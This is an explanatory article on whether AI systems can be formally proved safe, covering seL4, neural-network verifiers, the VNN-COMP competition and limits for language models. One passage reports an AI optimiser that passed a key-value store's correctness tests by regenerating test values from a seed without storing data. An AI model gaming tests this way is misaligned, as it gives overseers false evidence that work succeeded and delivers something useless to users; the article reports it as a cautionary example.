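# Can an AI system be proved to be transparent and self-correcting?

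## What would it mean to prove something about an AI system?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets an exact specification on every input in a stated set. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) trace the field to the 1980s and note that by 2000 engineers routinely ran automatic provers on chip designs and critical software. Current AI systems are harder to verify this way because their behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. Some developers and vendors nevertheless describe AI products as provably transparent, auditable or able to correct themselves.

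A hypothetical company sells an assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds, and its brochure promises that "our AI is provably self-correcting and auditable". "Self-correcting" describes the assistant's behaviour, meaning that it finds and repairs its own mistakes. "Auditable" means that an outsider can examine a refund afterwards and establish how it came about. "Provably" describes the strength of the evidence for both claims. An assistant can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, it might correct most of its mistakes without anyone having a proof of it, or keep perfect records and still repeat the same mistake every day.

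### A program nobody wrote

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules. A programmer at the refund company could write a line that sends every refund over $200 to a manager. Anyone who reads the programming language could then find that line and check the figure against company policy.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules written by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how such a system is trained. Developers build a network of simple processing units in layers and run an enormous number of examples through it. Whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called weights. Further rounds of training then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

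Most leading systems use a design called the transformer. The program cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer combines these lists with the weights to make new lists of numbers, called activations. A step called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for others, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The program then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. It uses the same weights for every customer but computes new activations for each email.

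The system has source code, but that code only does the arithmetic, and it would run just as well with weights that made the system refuse every refund. If training has produced anything like the $200 rule, the rule is somewhere in the weights, unlabeled. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A reviewer therefore has no written rule to compare with the intention behind it.

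It is still possible to prove theorems about an AI system. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is a precisely defined mathematical function, though a very long one. The hard part is stating theorems that are worth proving, and then finding the proofs.

### The six parts of a proved claim

A proof is a chain of deductions from stated assumptions to a conclusion, in which every step follows by a rule that a machine could check. The conclusion is a theorem, and it is always about a mathematical object. Write $f_w$ for the function that a network with weights $w$ computes. A typical theorem about it then has the form

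$$\text{given } A, \text{ for every input } x \text{ in } X:\ \varphi(x, f_w(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

Here $\varphi$ is a property such as "the refund does not exceed the price paid". The property and the set of inputs $X$ for which it should hold make up the specification, the exact statement of what someone wants to prove. The formula contains an object ($f_w$), a property ($\varphi$), a set of inputs ($X$), some assumptions ($A$) and a strength ("for every"). A sixth part, the checker, is not in the formula. It is the person or program that confirmed that the deductions are valid.

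The microkernel seL4 is a real case with all six filled in. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may touch. The paper *seL4* gives the size of the object as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The name "seL4" doesn't settle which object a proof covers, because some proved properties are unavailable on some platforms and configurations, according to seL4's overview. Specifying the object takes even more care for an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds content filters, web access and other software. A theorem about the weights alone doesn't cover those additions. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, and a theorem about the old weights doesn't automatically apply to new ones.

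The proofs of seL4 show that its binary code implements the behaviour in an abstract specification "and nothing more", and that data cannot be changed or read without permission. *The Proof*, an archival page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the work, cautions that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For some objects, the two are the same. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one line of arithmetic expresses everything anyone wants from the sum.

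For a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, no such line exists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that the specification would have to model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which concerns algorithms for running language models, illustrates the same limit. A proof can show that a procedure for choosing tokens reproduces the intended probabilities exactly, but researchers can only measure the quality of a model's answers.

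The adder has only 256 × 256, or 65,536, possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. The refund assistant has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of just 100 tokens. A proof has to cover a set that large by reasoning, without trying each message, or else cover a much smaller set.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them: the hardware works, about 340 lines of ARM assembly and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing. In 2009 the proof reached only the C code and assumed the compiler was correct; later work extended it to the binary on some processors and removed that assumption. The developers regard such a list as an advantage because a sceptic must examine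 only a few specific items by hand instead of thousands of lines, though those items do still need examining. Even a valid proof doesn't close what Krentsel and colleagues call the model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one, or the requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people actually want.

A proof can give an absolute guarantee, as with seL4, or a probabilistic one. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the strength of guarantees on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are near the bottom, and a proved bound on the probability of failure is near the top. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

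A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes give up, but its positive results still count as proofs, which an unsound verifier's do not. Outsiders can check a result without trusting the prover if it also produces a certificate, a record that a separate, simpler program can check. Finding a proof may take years, but Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a program that checks one at a few hundred lines. For most of the seL4 proof, the checker is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed to keep the part that must be trusted small. The last step, from C to binary, also relies on two automatic tools that the developers publicly rate as somewhat less trustworthy.

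Even with this much written down, people can still make careless claims about what has been proved. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides about seL4, Andronick accepts the slogan "the most verified microkernel" as true but warns that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

### Four things sold as "provable"

"Prove" has more than one meaning. In mathematics, a proof establishes by deduction that a property holds in every case the specification covers. For example, a proof about an 8-bit adder shows that its output equals the sum (modulo 256) for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs.

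A statistical guarantee is a bound on a failure rate that holds with stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. If failures are independent, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failing about 37% of the time ($e^{-1}$), so the test supports that bound with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound loosens to about three failures per million miles. These bounds hold only while road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers could start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

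A cryptographic proof can establish that a particular computation took place. Suppose a clinic sends a scan to a remote service and gets back a diagnosis with a short proof that the clinic's computer can check. If the check succeeds and the cryptography is unbroken, the clinic knows that the advertised model, rather than a cheaper substitute, produced this diagnosis from this scan, though the diagnosis may still be wrong.

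The weakest thing called proof is a record that people can inspect, such as a log of every email the refund assistant received, every refund it issued and every approval by a manager. Good records are useful evidence about past events, but they can't prove anything about future refunds. They can also miss what an investigator needs. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) lists logs that captured events without their context among the gaps that attackers have long exploited, and warns that with AI systems a fluent explanation can take the place of evidence.

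### Output, behaviour and process

A claim about an AI system can concern an output (one answer), its behaviour (the answers to a whole set of inputs) or its process (the computation that led to the answers). An output might be a mathematical proof, for example. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds, however the system came up with the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro build on this in proposing that even inscrutable AI systems should have to supply a safety proof with each action they recommend.

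Right answers can come from a bad process. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that was set to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that files a value under a name and returns it on request. The optimiser's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable recipe, so the program kept only the recipe's starting number and recreated each value when a test requested it. The program would have been useless with real customers' data.

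A proof about behaviour would have exposed this trick, since no program can return arbitrary values that it never stored. If a property concerns only inputs and outputs, and a proof covers every input, it doesn't matter how the system produces its outputs. The process does matter when nobody can cover every input, which is usually the case with language, or when the claim is about the process itself. Suppose the refund assistant turns down a request because of the customer's surname, and company policy would also have turned it down. The output is correct, but an auditor should still object. A theorem that ruled this out would have to cover the activations as well as the answer, and someone would first have to specify which patterns of activations count as using a surname.

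### The opening claim, part by part

| Part | In the brochure | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Our AI" | The version of the weights; whether the email filter, the payment software and later updates count |
| Property | "Self-correcting" and "auditable" | What counts as a mistake and as a repair; what an auditor must be able to establish |
| Inputs | Nothing | Which emails, in which languages, and whether fraudulent ones are included |
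| Assumptions | Nothing | For instance, that the order database is accurate and that nobody alters the logs |
| Strength | "Provably" | Every case, or a failure rate with a stated confidence |
| Checker | Nothing | Someone or something other than the vendor that can confirm the result |

The property is the hardest part to specify. An example is "whenever the assistant issues a refund that was not due, it reverses the refund within a day." Whether a refund was due can depend on whether a parcel arrived, which a theorem about a network cannot establish. An assistant could also satisfy this property by reversing every refund, due or not, much as the key-value store satisfied its tests.

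Calling a system self-correcting raises the separate problem of who checks it, because the assistant may be the only judge of whether it made a mistake. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a preprint, ranks verification schemes by where their standard of correctness comes from, and it ranks a model's own assurance that it has checked its work lowest.

A narrower promise could have all six parts. The company might claim that a given build of its payment software never releases more than $200 without a manager's digital signature, whatever the email contained, provided that the signing key is safe and there is no other route to the bank. It might also publish a certificate that anyone could check. That would be a full deductive proof, but it would be about software that a person wrote, and it would hold even if the learned part of the product chose its refunds at random.

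## How is a neural network formally verified?

Verifiers for neural networks usually work with a simple kind of specification: a set $X$ of inputs, and a set $B$ of bad outputs that the network $f$ must never give on them. The verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X:\ f(x) \text{ is not in } B.$$

Suppose the network classifies road signs. $X$ could contain every image that differs from one photo of a stop sign by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel, and $B$ every output in which another sign scores at least as high as "stop". The property is then local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input. A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output is in $B$), or run out of time before doing either.

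### Why the problem is hard

Most networks that people verify are built from a simple function called the ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds. If the sign of every ReLU's input were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and checking the property would be easy. But the inputs to $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ sign patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for a network of 300 ReLUs.

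Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades, and most believe that none exists.

This is because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A single ReLU can test a clause, since $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLUs per variable can test whether its value is exactly 0 or 1, because $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a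 - 1)$ is zero only at those two points. A verifier that can determine whether the network ever reaches a certain output can therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and a verifier may still be both sound and complete, but it can't always be fast. Four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles in one set of problems, with up to 100 variables per puzzle. Another set concerns small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Researchers' first runs of those queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

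### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Verifiers avoid going through the patterns of signs one at a time by computing bounds on the output. A toy network shows how. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x), \quad x \in [0, 1].$$

The output is always 0. Suppose someone wants a proof that $y$ stays below 0.3.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes a range of values through the network step by step. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, so is each ReLU's output, so the computed range for their difference is $[-1,1]$. This bound is sound because it contains the true output, but it is too loose to prove anything about 0.3. The method treats the two ReLUs as independent, so it allows for the first to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which can't happen because both have the same input.

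One remedy is to cut the input range into $k$ equal pieces and bound each piece separately. Within a piece, each ReLU varies by at most $1/k$, so the difference lies in $[-1/k, 1/k]$. Three pieces give a bound of 0.33, which is too loose, and four give 0.25, which proves the property. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound, splits the region wherever the bound is too loose, and repeats on the parts. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four makes 1,024 pieces, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and would need $4^{3072}$ pieces.

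A better remedy is to keep the bounds as formulas in $x$ instead of plain numbers. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) explains the most successful version, CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, then substitutes backward from the output to the input. In the toy network, $x$ is never negative, so both ReLUs are stable, meaning that their input doesn't change sign anywhere in the set. A stable ReLU is exactly linear. Here $\text{ReLU}(x) = x$, so $y = x - x = 0$, and the proof takes one step without any cutting.

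Linear bounds become loose when a ReLU is unstable. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$ instead. No single line now matches the ReLU, but for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1).$$

To bound $y$ from above, one takes the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the one being subtracted:

$$y \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) - \alpha x \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\right)x.$$

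With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ the right-hand side reaches 1 at one end of the range, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it is 0.5 everywhere. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by adjusting them gradually, much as training adjusts a network. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the search doesn't find the best one.

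The best bound, 0.5, is still above 0.3, so the verifier has to split. If it splits at $x = 0$, both ReLUs are stable in each half, and $y = 0$ follows. For images, the strongest tools also split on the sign of a ReLU's input, because there are too many pixels to split the input itself. Once every ReLU is stable, the network is linear and the verifier can give a complete answer. In the worst case it has to split on every ReLU, which again produces $2^n$ patterns, but good bounds usually let it decide a region long before that.

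### What verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for giving up or running out of time, and it lost 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers then rescaled the points so that each benchmark, or set of related instances, counted equally.

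α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, won the 2026 neural network verification competition. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the 2026 main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. This rate is a poor guide to how a verifier would do on somebody's own network, because the people who proposed the test problems picked networks and properties that suited the competition and sometimes simplified them first.

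Many of the properties concerned the local robustness of image classifiers. Others came from engineering. For example, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part should keep its estimate within a given range, and one that predicts settings for a power grid shouldn't violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. Some of the sets of inputs were tiny. In one benchmark, the property was that a robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the only benchmark about language, the network to be verified was a classifier of some 4,000 parameters (mostly weights) that takes a language model's numerical summary of a sentence as input. The language model itself was not included.

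Ladner and colleagues report these sizes and results for four of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Regions of a 6-dimensional state space | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers with 2 or 3 layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
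| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a bad measure of how hard it is to verify. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter classifier, but only two could prove any of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. A change to a single pixel can leave most ReLUs stable however large the network is, whereas a claim about a whole region of flight states makes many of them unstable. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

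The transformers were hard to verify even though the proposers had cut them down to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies exponentials, and straight-line bounds fit these operations less tightly than they fit a ReLU. The two models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

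Local robustness is also a weak property because it holds only around one given input, so a proof about one photo of a stop sign doesn't cover the next photo. Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), local verifiers handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier method for global robustness reached 15 ReLUs. The paper's tool handles up to 500 by following two inputs through the network together and bounding the difference between them. It verifies a weaker form of global robustness, which covers only pairs for which the network is confident about both answers. This restriction is needed because there has to be a boundary between classes, and nearby inputs on either side of it will always get different answers.

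Robustness doesn't imply correctness either. A network that answers "stop" to every image is perfectly robust, globally as well as locally.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. In certified training, the algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each training image and adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest throughout the region. The resulting networks tend to have tighter bounds but are somewhat less accurate.

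One of the competition's benchmarks used six classifiers trained this way. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, one network had 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.19% and 35.49%.

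Some of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy is due to the verifier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the queries for the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, and on 14.33% for a wider network trained for the same perturbation size (2/255). The wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) and lower certified accuracy (60.28%), so it looks less robust. But if all the unfinished queries were true, its certified accuracy would be about 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one, so it is not known which network is more robust.

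These percentages also cover only a fixed set of test images. To get the same guarantee for images from a customer's camera, a company would have to run the verifier on each one and decide what to do with any image it couldn't verify.

### Who verifies the verifier?

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. The competition's table of incorrect results for the main track lists 955 for Agate, an early tool by one developer; 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall; 58 for nnenum; and 1 for α,β-CROWN, the winner. The winner's error came from a benchmark in which the proposers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

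These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, since anyone can run the network on it and see that it fails. A false proof is much worse, and the competition can catch one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the answer is known in advance.

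A tool can earn full marks on a benchmark without proving its verdicts. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on two benchmarks because its guesses there were right. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 properties of the image transformers as proved, compared with 123 for the winner. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images for which an attack could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Perhaps ACT did prove all 200, but it had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and the competition did not independently check ACT's proofs.

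A certificate would settle such cases. For the toy network on $[0,1]$, it could list the four pieces with a bound for each, and a short program could confirm that the pieces cover the whole range and that every bound is right. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet, but Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. Until it does, most users of a verifier have to trust its code, and a good competition record is only evidence from testing.

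Vibecheck came second, close behind α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results in the main track. Its two developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Checkable certificates would matter even more for a verifier made this way.

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about a network that computes with real numbers, as in the mathematics above, but computers round after almost every operation. In the common 64-bit format, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes out slightly larger than $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$, so a sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds its terms. LeCates and Wu say that their tool, like existing state-of-the-art verifiers, also computes its bounds with rounded numbers, so its guarantees hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". PyRAT's developers claim that their tool, which came third, accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on an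 ordinary processor.

Rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when an output lies close to the edge of the bad set, and an attacker can look for inputs that produce such outputs. Jia and Rinard (2020), cited in *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), exploited numerical error to refute claims of robustness. The competition has had the same problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output meets the definition of a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation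 is also rounded, so borderline cases could still give different results on another machine.

The verified network may also differ from the one a company runs. Developers typically train a network in one software framework, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to a verifier. The export can change how the network pads the edges of an image or which words it ignores, and the proof then covers the exported network rather than the one the company runs.

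TorchLean is an attempt to close this gap. George and colleagues define the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, and use that definition to run it, train it and prove things about it. Outside solvers can still search for proofs, but Lean has to check the certificates they produce. TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit rounded arithmetic, so a theorem can be about rounded numbers instead of ideal ones.

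So far, verification works only at a small scale. Of 30 robustness properties of a network that reads handwritten digits, interval bounds in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6. An outside solver reported 13, but Lean had not checked its results. Exact rounding is also slow. One step in the design of a controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long.

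Some parts of the verification are assumed rather than proved. The checks of the 6 properties relied on the computer's built-in arithmetic, which cannot be reasoned about within Lean. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but the code for those chips is outside the proof. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code matches the definition in Lean, which developers can test but have not proved.

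## What can be proved about a language model?

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a tool that can compute bounds for the image classifier VGG-16 on a single graphics processor. Researchers can prove much less about GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, even though it is slightly smaller (124 million parameters against VGG-16's 138 million).

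### Why text is harder than images

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every input. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take $50{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{94}$. A machine that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{35}$. To do better, a verifier has to use some structure in the inputs or the network.

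There are even more possible small photos than short messages, but brightness varies almost continuously, so one set of bounds can cover a whole range of nearly identical images. Tokens don't vary continuously; for example, no token is halfway between "refund" and "invoice".

Verifiers get around this by starting one step later, from the list of numbers that stands for each token (its embedding), and covering a small range around those numbers. Almost none of the points in that range correspond to any text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets every number in the embeddings of GPT-2 small and a smaller model vary by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which it puts at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. A range that small around a customer's email contains no other email, so a proof about it doesn't cover anything else the customer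 could have typed.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a region that contains other texts. For each word, they take the embeddings of all its synonyms and fill in the space between them, which covers every combination of synonyms at once. But the model's prediction often isn't robust across such a region, and then no verifier can prove that it is. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of their tests.

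It also isn't clear that a language model's prediction should stay the same when the input changes slightly. A stop sign is still a stop sign when the photo gets slightly darker, but a sentence has many acceptable continuations. People want a language model to be harmless or honest, and neither property has an exact specification.

### Bounds for attention

Attention gives every pair of tokens a score. The program multiplies a list of numbers from the first token (the query) entry by entry with a list from the second (the key), then adds up the products, of which there are 64 in GPT-2 small. A verifier has to handle products in which both factors are uncertain, whereas elsewhere in a network it mostly multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights.

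Suppose a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$. Since $(1+q)(1-k)$ can't be negative, multiplying it out gives

$$qk \;\le\; 1 + q - k.$$

This bound is linear, as verifiers require, and it is exact when $q = -1$ or $k = 1$. At $q = 1, k = -1$, however, it allows a value of 3 although the product is $-1$. Swapping $q$ and $k$ gives a second bound, $qk \le 1 - q + k$, which is exact at that point but just as loose at $q = -1, k = 1$.

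The smaller of the two bounds is always at least as good as either, but it is not linear, and carrying both versions of every product through the network would take exponentially long. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both bounds by writing the smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ as $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. Verifiers can already enclose a ReLU between straight lines and tune the slopes. Across 1,400 tasks on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including the compact language model TinyBERT, their method gave tighter results for most tasks but took longer. They still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage". Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also propose adjustable linear bounds for these sums of products.

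The next step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so a change to one score changes every weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly when a verifier has a separate range for each score. The worst case always puts every score at one end of its range. For 128 tokens, that leaves $2^{128}$ combinations to check, but sorting the tokens by their effect on the result cuts the number to 129.

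On a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the exact solution raised the share of proved cases from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of perturbation, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On artificial attention problems, the method proved 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. An ordinary customer email has far more than 32 tokens. Many of the unproved cases may well be true, since the best attacks on average failed to break them. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from separate score ranges alone. It would also need information such as how the scores depend on one another, how they relate to the numbers that the softmax weights multiply, or which combinations within the ranges cannot occur.

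Errors also grow from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a two-layer example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, let the first layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and let the second compute $y_1 + y_2$. The result is $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2, 2]$. Interval bounds treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent and give $[-4, 4]$, which is twice as wide. If ten such pairs of layers followed one another, the interval would be 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this error, but each product and softmax adds slack that later layers can magnify.

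Adding hardware reduces a verifier's peak memory but does much less to reduce the slack in its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of spreading a verifier over two graphics processors. Splitting all of the work halved peak memory but forced parts of the computation to use interval bounds, and for a six-layer network the results differed from the single-processor bounds by more than 700. Splitting only the stored weights reproduced the original bounds to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks, which have no attention.

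### GPT-2 from end to end

Zhang and colleagues report a check of GPT-2 small from the embeddings to the next-token prediction, and believe it is the first such check at that size. Their method describes sets of activations with polynomials instead of straight lines. When it multiplies two linear formulas, it keeps the resulting quadratic, which other verifiers would replace with a plane. To handle many layers, it approximates them with a linear formula that fits at the actual input and adds an error term to cover the difference.

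The result depends on that error term being large enough. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that guarantees this, but it is very loose. On a four-layer test model, the estimate they prefer was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed value. For GPT-2, they therefore double the largest error measured in a sample. They call their certified results sound, and a search for counterexamples on 150 inputs, at three sizes of perturbation each, found none. But an error outside the sample could still be more than twice as large as any in it, so the end-to-end result is better described as a demanding test than as a proof. The method is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

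Ladner and Althoff think today's verifiers can't handle a full language model on regions as large as theirs, because the bounds become too loose to be useful. They propose verifying each block of layers separately and then joining the results. This would work if the set of outputs proved for one block always fell inside the set of inputs assumed for the next. So far it doesn't, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the set they used was about five times too small. Retraining the blocks to give tighter bounds might close the gap, but nobody has yet shown this for a whole model.

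### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This does not rule out verifying a particular language model, because the theorem is about a single algorithm that works for every program.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever pays the same refund twice. Take any program $P$ that has nothing to do with refunds, and write a new program that runs $P$ and, if $P$ ever stops, pays one refund twice. The new program pays a refund twice exactly when $P$ stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, so no such checker can exist.

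The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as the developers of seL4 did. It also allows a sound verifier that sometimes gives no answer. And it doesn't apply to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its inputs and answers. Such a network has finitely many inputs and every run ends, so running it on all of them would settle any question that a program can check answer by answer. But that would take $10^{94}$ runs, which is too many to carry out.

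Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model can use tools. An assistant that writes and runs code, saves notes to files and reads them back later could carry out any computation if its memory were unlimited. Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the assistant is a finite system, but it has too many possible states to check them all in practice.

The theorem can also apply to the rule itself. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, note that whether a piece of code is secure is undecidable in general. So even for a small model with short answers, "never writes insecure code" has to be replaced with a rule that a program can decide, such as "never writes code that this scanner flags".

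### Translating a model into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the network with a weighted automaton, a simpler object with a finite number of states. Each token moves the automaton between states along weighted arrows. To find the weight of a whole text, one multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds the products. Computer scientists have long had methods to compare such automata, shrink them and check their properties.

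To translate the network into an automaton, Agarwal and colleagues first show that attention for a given last token can be computed in one pass through the text, keeping two running quantities, one for the total of the exponentials and one for the weighted values. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every possible ending, and the network's output for the combined text in each cell. If the table has rank $r$ (all its rows are combinations of $r$ of them), an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise, a smaller automaton can approximate it.

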